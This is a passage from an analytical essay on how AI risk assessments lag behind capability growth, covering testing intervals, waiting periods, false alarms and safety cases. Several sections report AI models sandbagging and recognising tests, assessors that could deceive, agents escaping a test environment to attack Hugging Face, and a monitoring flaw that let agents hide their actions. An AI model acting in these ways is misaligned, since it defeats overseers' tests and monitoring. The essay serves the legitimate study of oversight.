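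It is less clear how much danger comes with the speed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". That is broadly true, but a benchmark index cannot show which risks will increase or when.

The estimates themselves show a lag. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. The figure rose to 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, and to 1.9 in METR's study. METR explained that its figure was higher than Haiku's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three such models had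 finished training between July and October. Anyone relying on the public models would therefore have seen a slower trend than the one inside the company.

### Testing intervals and reviews in practice

Anthropic tried testing more often but gave it up. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of post-training improvements such as better prompting and tools. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. If the doubling time is four months, the change raises the possible growth between checks from 1.7 to 2.8 times.

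In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how wide a buffer should be. It asked its staff for informal forecasts of future capability instead. Each of the two changes is defensible on its own, but together they allowed more growth between checks and made the safety margin less definite.

If AI agents had been able to run the routine evaluations in 2024, Anthropic might have kept its three-month schedule while its staff still improved their methods. But the people who improve the methods are often the same people who interpret surprising results, and more frequent tests produce more of those results.

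Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should manage risk the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing the problems, and revising it. In his view, a quick and poorly justified assessment can be better than a rigorous one that comes too late, provided that the developer keeps revising it and lists the questions it leaves open.

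Trials with people are the hardest part of risk assessment to speed up. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but that the results of such studies remain ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

A late result can still be useful, depending on what it shows. If a trial shows that an older model helped novices a great deal, a newer and stronger model probably helps them at least as much, so the warning stays relevant. But if the older model was no help, the developer learns little about the newer one. Late results can therefore justify imposing a limit long after they can no longer justify lifting one.

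Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports up to six months apart, and each covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the information in the previous one may be seven months old. Capability would grow by a factor of 3.4 in that time if it doubled every four months. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice.

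Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis, outside its regular schedule, within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This suits sudden jumps better than a fixed schedule does, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and it has set no deadline for doing so.

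Outside review adds more time. Anthropic asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and requires a full review only when the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and contains significant redactions. METR's voluntary reviews show how long the work has taken so far:

- Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the part on automated research on 8 May, about ten weeks later. By then the review no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said that its conclusions applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so not to Claude Mythos Preview.
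- METR's own Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026 came out on 19 May, according to the dated list in METR's *Featured Research*, seven weeks after the period it described.
- On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier.

In the November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.9 times in 113 days. An early warning loses much of its use when an outside reviewer finds only sixteen weeks later that the threshold was plausibly crossed, even if the review is careful and correct.

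One way to reduce the number of reviews is to stop tying them to individual models. In a November 2025 progress report, METR planned periodic assessments of whole companies, drawing on capability tests, signs of real-world impact and information it requests from the developers. An assessor then need not start over with each release, but there is still a gap between assessments. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation had the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. That six-month interval is as long as the 26 weeks in the worked example, without counting the time needed for analysis and review.

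### Making the model wait

If assessment can only get so fast, the other option is to slow the AI development it has to keep up with. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which announced that Anthropic would adopt an experimental waiting period. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The announcement came with a separate delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run.

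Amodei wants the law to go further and bar a much more capable model from helping advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, again with an exemption for safety work. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes this as one of five principles for regulating frontier developers. The wait is meant to slow full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, before it starts. Amodei distinguishes this from people using AI as an aid to research, which is common now.

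The length of a waiting period determines which assessments can be finished within it. The table compares how long Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks and METR's recent reviews took with the three waiting periods.

| Work | Time | Fits in 14 days | Fits in 60 days | Fits in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | 1–2 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review, as Anthropic requests it | 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
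| METR's review of the February report | About 73 days | No | No | Yes |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, from start to publication | 85 days | No | No | Yes |
| METR's review of the August report, counted from 15 July | 113 days | No | No | No |

METR was not working to a deadline set by a waiting period in any of these cases, and might have gone faster with one. Even so, 14 days is enough for automated tests and little else. Ninety days would be enough for most of the outside work, but not for a long laboratory trial.

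The wait also slows development directly, but by less than its full length, because the developer keeps working with its previous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model lets researchers work 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI and the new one 1.9 times. If the new model is held back for 14 days, they lose about a day and a half of progress. If the new model would let them work four times as fast, they lose about eight days, or about 52 with a 90-day wait. A waiting period therefore slows development most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when a regulator would most want extra time.

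The length of the wait would matter even more if AI systems could build their successors unaided. Each generation might then take only days to build, but a 14-day wait would limit the process to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Amodei said that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. He argued that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

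Reuters took the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of competitive pressure. His account of the market supports that reading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days after every advance could lose most of such a lead, while a law that applied to all of them would leave their order roughly unchanged.

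Critics doubt that the voluntary wait means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as the safety work that the wait exempts. This is a serious weakness because some safety work, such as a better method for monitoring training runs, may also help a developer train a more capable model. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and it could in principle make the same progress through smaller updates that never trigger the wait. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check some of this, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that the laboratories were not giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised.

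A waiting period has one advantage over most limits because it does not depend on an accurate measurement of danger. Someone has to judge that a model is more capable than its predecessors, but the wait then lasts a set time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach on the same day, with evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. To enforce such limits, a regulator would have to measure how far AI had surpassed human intelligence in time to act, and would again face the full assessment lag.

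### Continuous monitoring and false alarms

Of all the parts of the lag, AI systems could come closest to eliminating the interval between assessments. With checks every 26 weeks, a new ability goes unnoticed for 13 weeks on average, and capability grows by a factor of 1.7 in that time if it doubles every four months. With weekly checks, the average delay is half a week and the growth about 2 percent. Continuous monitoring would also catch jumps between scheduled tests, and models that a developer uses internally for months before releasing them. The Frontier Model Forum hopes that automated evaluations and measurements taken during training can show early which models deserve the slower, more expensive assessments. It also warns that benchmark results may be uninformative early on, before further training has prepared a model for use.

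More frequent checks bring more false alarms. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once in two years, and a test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Over those two years, a developer that tests every six months runs four tests and can expect 0.2 false alarms, while one that tests weekly runs 104 and can expect about five for one real event. If specialists need three weeks to clear each false alarm, they will spend about 16 weeks on those from weekly testing. The burden is smaller if repeated tests of one model make the same mistake, since the specialists have to clear it only once, and larger if the developer is watching for ten dangers instead of one. Staff who have cleared several false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously.

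The developer can raise the threshold for an alarm, but it then detects real cases later, which restores some of the delay that monitoring was supposed to remove. Frequent testing also doesn't help when a test can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so running those tests every week would set off the same alarm each time.

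A developer can act on a quick test while it waits for a slower trial. If the quick test is positive, the developer applies the safeguards or the limit at once, then uses the slow trial to decide whether to lift them. Karnofsky's buffer works this way, and Anthropic says it has taken a similar precautionary approach when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The trial still takes months, but during that time the public is protected and the developer must delay releases or maintain extra safeguards. This gives the developer a strong reason to make the trial faster, but also a reason to settle for one that is too short to find anything.

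## When evidence produced by AI can be trusted

When an AI auditor tests a model, a finding of danger is easier to check than a finding of safety. If the auditor reports that the model lied to a user or broke into a computer without permission, people can read the transcript, give the same instructions to the same version of the model and see whether it happens again, so it hardly matters how reliable the auditor is. A reassuring result is harder to check because it doesn't show whether the model was harmless or the search was poor, for example because the trial was too short to find anything.

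Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success on a task sets a lower bound on its ability, but a failure sets no upper bound, because further training, better tools or a different way of asking might bring success. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5 percent of one common type of software flaw in a published benchmark. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer with a tripwire at 50 percent would have taken the first result as evidence of a wide safety margin.

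### What a clean result is worth

A small calculation shows how different the two kinds of finding are. Suppose that before any test a developer puts the chance that its model has some dangerous ability at 30 percent. Let s be the chance that the test detects the ability if the model has it, and f the chance of a false alarm if the model doesn't. The chance that the model has the ability is then:

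after a clean result = 0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7(1 − f)]

after an alarm = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7f)

The table uses invented values of s and sets f at 5 percent. In the last column, f falls to 1 percent because people have replayed each alarm and discarded most of the false ones.

| Chance that the test detects a real ability (s) | After a clean result | After an alarm | After an alarm that people have checked |
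|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 4 percent | 89 percent | 97 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 81 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 63 percent | 90 percent |

An alarm that has been verified means much the same thing whether the search was thorough or careless. But a clean result from a careless search barely lowers the estimated probability of a problem, from 30 percent to 27. To interpret a clean result, the developer must know how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed, and nobody can learn that by rereading the transcripts of a test that found nothing.

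Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations provide no strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. This claim is too sweeping for weak models, because a model that fails Karnofsky's quick tests after a serious effort to help it is very unlikely to have the tripwire capability. Once models pass those tests, evidence that they lack the capability has to come from harder tests, where a failure is much more likely to be the tester's fault.

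Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse. Testers can show that people cannot exploit a model without finding everything it could do, as long as they are better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of it. Testers can have advantages, such as a copy of the model without its refusal training, but they lose them if an attacker steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 fell short of this standard.

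Anthropic's comparison of its automated search for jailbreaks with its bug bounty is the right kind of evidence because it measures the search against people who were trying to do the same thing. If such a system finds no way past a safeguard, that is some evidence of what bounty hunters would find, but much weaker evidence of what a hostile state's specialists would find. No comparable benchmark exists for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model could use abilities that testers failed to elicit, so the testers would have to be better at eliciting its abilities than the model is at using them.

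AI assessors are therefore much better suited to triggering limits than to lifting them. The case for letting them help lift a limit is strongest where the danger is misuse and someone has compared their search for problems with one by capable people.

### When an alarm is wrong

Replaying a transcript confirms what the model did in the test, but the test may have been misleading. In Song and Qi's simulations, an agent that appeared to launder money moved none, and the language model that simulated the online services may have accepted requests that a real bank would refuse. An auditor can also add so many temptations that the situation looks fictional, and the model may respond as if it were helping to write a story. Graders make mistakes too, and a high score can depend on whether they count cheating as success.

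Some of these errors are easy to catch. Running the same test on an ordinary model shows whether the behaviour is unusual, as it did for Bloom's self-promoting model. Rare behaviour takes more work to confirm. If a model does something once in 2,000 runs, a tester needs about 6,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. AI systems can do those runs cheaply, so people need to read only the few that matter. But neither comparing models nor repeating runs can establish whether a weapon design would work outside the simulation.

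The case for imposing the limit first and checking afterwards is stronger because a missed danger may do irreversible damage, while a false alarm delays work. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models works roughly this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated systems examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The pause applies to single training runs and experiments, where it causes little disruption. A company would find it much harder to follow the same rule for a product that millions of people use.

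### Dangers that the tests miss

In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the tests failed to elicit the model's full abilities, and better tools fixed the problem. Tests can also miss a danger because they don't resemble the work the model later does. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. A model that persists at a task for a long time has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding monitoring and further training.

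Testers can look only for dangers that someone has thought of, and an AI system that writes tests mostly from past cases has the same limitation. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model may be able to learn a missing skill from the material it is working with. It could then seem harmless when tested on each part of a dangerous task and still complete the whole task.

Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, is harder to deal with because the model works against the tester. A model that recognised a test of hacking ability could fail on purpose, and its developer would then choose security measures that were too weak. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on correctly solved examples of the task, which rewards it for using an ability it had been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software vulnerabilities,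 where people can supply the examples. It would not work for an attack that no human has discovered, because no examples would exist.

This part of their case is an argument without experimental support. Developers have also treated sandbagging as a problem they cannot yet measure well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists it among the company's "research categories", which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. The tracked categories, such as biology and cybersecurity, have mature tests and safeguards.

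Evidence from AI is harder to trust when models test the safeguards meant to contain them. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses teams of its strongest models to try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A successful attempt reveals a real weakness, but a failed one could mean either that the containment is sound or that the models didn't try their hardest. Having people and other developers' models attack the same system would help show which explanation is right.

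### Models that recognise a test

A model can make a behavioural test worthless by behaving well only until the test is over. The best-known experiment on this is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings. They then trained models to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting, and the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 took covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

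The training cut measured covert behaviour by a factor of more than 30. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they had this awareness and more likely to when they lacked it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

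Later work suggests that what a model writes about being tested is a poor guide to whether it has detected the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six openly available models on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity gave a direction from "test" towards "real use", and new prompts could be scored by how far along it their activity lay. In every model, the score from the best layer separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

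The models' answers seldom showed awareness of being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each model, and for every model it found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. For individual prompts, the correlation between the internal score and the grade was weak and never exceeded 0.19. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the "test" end, several models more often mentioned being tested.

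A score of 0.7 is modest, Heidari and colleagues reported results from the best layer of each model, and maths problems differ from ordinary chats in other ways besides being tests. The weak correlation is also unsurprising, since so few answers showed any awareness. The models were far smaller than those at the frontier. Still, the study gives developers good reason not to assume that a model that doesn't mention a test is unaware of it. Anthropic measured its improvements to Petri partly by the drop in how often models remarked on being tested, so the realism of Petri's scenarios may have improved less than those figures suggest.

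Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The evaluator was right to refuse, since a result showing no problems would have meant little. But a developer that needs an assessment before it can release a model must then either wait for better tests or decide without an assessment.

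Song and Qi saw something similar in the auditor they trained on examples of manipulative behaviour. They gave it a standard personality questionnaire that it had not seen in training, and under ordinary conditions it reported low levels of callousness and manipulation. When they told it that the results were only for internal use and that it could be completely honest, its scores rose by about one point on the questionnaire's scale. An untrained version told to play a manipulative character scored high under both conditions. Song and Qi wanted the trained auditor to conceal these traits because real criminals hide their motives, but the result suggests that asking an AI assessor questions may not be a reliable way to check it.

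### Assessors that share the fault, or the owner

AI assessors are easy to add, but adding more helps little if they all miss the same dangers. Suppose that each of five assessors has a 50 percent chance of detecting a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about 3 percent of the time. Now suppose that all five share a blind spot containing a fifth of such abilities, and that each detects 62.5 percent of the rest. Each assessor's overall detection rate is still 50 percent, but all five now miss the ability about 21 percent of the time. Adding a hundred more assessors with the same blind spot would lower that only to about 20 percent.

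Language models share many blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Training models to be helpful and harmless creates one of these blind spots. Song and Qi asked a Google model to write 1,000 examples of manipulative conversation for training their auditor, and only 598 remained after they removed its refusals. An auditor trained on the remaining examples may be weakest on the worst behaviour, where it is needed most. An assessor made by the same developer as the model it assesses may also share more specific faults with that model, such as those caused by errors in the training data or reward signals used for both.

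A worse possibility is that the AI assessor may itself be deceptive. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated April 2026, warns that AI systems may come to manipulate the evidence they analyse. It calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect", but does not define those standards. Anthropic includes this demand in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Its own plan for the same threshold includes AI analysis of development records, systematic alignment assessments and outside review.

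A company's own assessor can give misleading results without any deception, because the company chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, when to stop looking and what to publish. When GPT-5 acted as a judge in Petri, it was lenient towards OpenAI's models. This could be bias or an idea of good behaviour that it shares with those models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

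Human assessors employed by AI companies face pressure as well. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in 2026, saying that the companies building the technology were not being nearly careful enough (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers believed they were dismissed for their safety advocacy (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they know about the dispute. But if an AI assessor gives unwelcome answers, a company can retrain or replace it without anyone outside finding out.

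### Checks on AI assessors

The most direct way to estimate s, the chance that an assessor detects a real problem, is to plant flaws and count how many the assessor misses. These tests have been small so far. Anthropic's red-teaming agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Testing with more planted flaws would narrow that range, and AI systems could help create them. But natural flaws are probably harder to find, and a model that became deceptive by itself may hide its deception better than one that researchers instructed to deceive.

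Real incidents also provide tests with known answers. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the records through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. But the engineers already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence of whether the system would catch the next one.

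Using assessors from several developers, as Petri's pilot did with its five models, reduces the influence of any one company. It helps least with faults common to the whole industry. It may require a developer to show confidential transcripts to a rival's model, unless that model can run on the developer's own computers.

People can seldom repeat all of an AI assessor's work. Suppose a judge model clears nearly all of the 7,770 transcripts in a batch the size of Petri's pilot. If people read 100 of the cleared transcripts at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the judge missed problems in fewer than about 3 percent of them, which could still be about 230 transcripts. Researchers usually read the highest-scoring transcripts, which confirms alarms efficiently but doesn't show what the judge missed. Anyone relying on a clean result should also read a random sample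 of the low-scoring ones.

Outside reviewers can find errors that a company and its software have missed, if they have enough access. In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system over three weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An agent could therefore have misbehaved while the monitoring record showed no problem. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

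Outside reviewers still have only partial access to AI companies. When OpenAI engaged four outside organisations in November 2026, critics complained of narrow scopes, lists of pre-approved employees and no access to the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that talking to employees shows reviewers what they are missing. Such access matters most when an assessment finds no danger. A reviewer can confirm a reported danger from a transcript, but needs to know which tests nobody ran to judge whether a clean result means the system is safe.

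### Evidence required before training continues

An if-then commitment normally lets a developer proceed until someone finds danger, so training continues if no one notices a danger that exists. A safety case reverses this default by requiring the developer to argue that its system is safe before proceeding. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In an early set of safety case sketches, Anthropic said that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible and that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

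OpenAI moved towards this arrangement after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, while it gathered more evidence of alignment, it kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

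Several of the proposed measures would make AI-produced evidence harder to corrupt. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes storing records of agents' actions so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them later. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, and monitors that read it for misconduct would stop working. Developers would also measure how often models recognise tests, and a rate above a set level would block further progress. Heidari and colleagues' findings suggest that a limit based only on what models write could be easy to meet.

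IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. Under the approval plan it describes, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously, but they and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

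The proposal uses AI-produced evidence where it is least reliable. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often assume that a model cannot do harm with a dangerous ability it does not show in tests, and that warning signs will appear before the danger does. A developer under pressure to resume training can now generate thousands of test results that show no danger to support both assumptions. OpenAI's guidelines try to address this with worst-case stress tests, replays of past incidents and written dissents that describe how the run could go wrong.

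Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought these steps would be far better than existing practice but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that listing risks one by one leaves out those that nobody has listed. He also wanted OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model tried to misbehave, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. Otherwise, a model that gave up to wait for a better moment would have no recorded incidents.

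The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, and a central system can stop a running task within 35 seconds. The requirement ensures that each of these tasks has an approved safety argument, but the quality of that argument still depends on the people who approve it.

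Outside assessors will examine part of the evidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research is to test: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no subversive reasoning proves little if such reasoning would go undetected. Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them.

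By December OpenAI wanted to extend the same burden of proof to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models improve. OpenAI proposed to set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

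## Ambiguous evidence and disputed thresholds

If-then commitments are easiest to apply when people agree that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models had clearly approached its biology thresholds, but that it was very unsure whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade rival companies and governments to act too. It did adopt the safeguards as a precaution, but concluded that its own uncertainty weakened its case to others.

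### Biology tests that no longer settle the question

The quick tests lost their value as models improved, because strong models now pass whether or not they could coach a novice through making a weapon. Suppose a developer estimates a 10 percent chance that its model has this ability. If every model with the ability passes the test, and so do 95 percent of strong models without it, a pass raises the estimate only to 10.5 percent. Having an AI system write and grade a thousand more questions of the same kind would hardly change the estimate.

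Trials with people can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2 percent of those with help from AI succeeded, against 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the figures are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A later task-by-task estimate put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a wide interval. People can therefore cite either the success rates or the later estimate, depending on how much danger they already expected.

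The trial by Hong and colleagues could not have settled whether AI had crossed Karnofsky's tripwire either. He suggested setting it at a chance of success above 10 percent for a novice with help from AI. Even if the laboratory work were a perfect stand-in for making a weapon, four successes among 77 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. The trial had roughly 77 people in each group, but it would have needed about 430 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. It also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

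In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. In April, version 3.1 of its policy had described models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current version, 3.4, describes models that can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new wording requires less damage but more capable assistance, so a model could cross the threshold under one wording and not the other.

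In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached this threshold. Expert teams worked with the model on two demanding scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

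The model saved nearly twice as much time as its predecessor by one measure, but by another it was still far from producing a workable plan. Mowshowitz agreed that it probably had not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have shown that it had. Without such a standard, a series of modest improvements can add up to a crossing without anyone having to decide that it has happened.

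### The threshold for automated AI research

The most contested threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help, but none for speeding up AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It has since reworded the research threshold several times, according to the changelog in version 3.4.

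| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is double the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely |

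A developer could in principle have checked whether a model met the entry-level threshold by giving it a junior researcher's work. The doubling test concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which no test of a single model can measure. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by nine in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the test, because it does not necessarily double progress.

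The July change affects cases in which AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without AI was 10 points a year on some index. Growth in computing power then slows, so progress would now be 6 points a year without AI but is 13 with it. That is 2.2 times the expected rate without AI, which meets the April wording, but only 1.3 times the old record, which does not meet the July wording. Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might just be continuing, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

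The reasoning is sound as far as speed goes, because testers and regulators have to keep up with progress whatever caused it. But AI would be doing more than half of the work in this example, and the more of its research a developer hands to AI systems, the more chances those systems have to sabotage their successors or the evidence about them. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that danger, so the July wording leaves a gap only if the company applies the sabotage threshold less strictly.

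### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Several measures of the acceleration now exist, and they disagree because they measure different things.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February |
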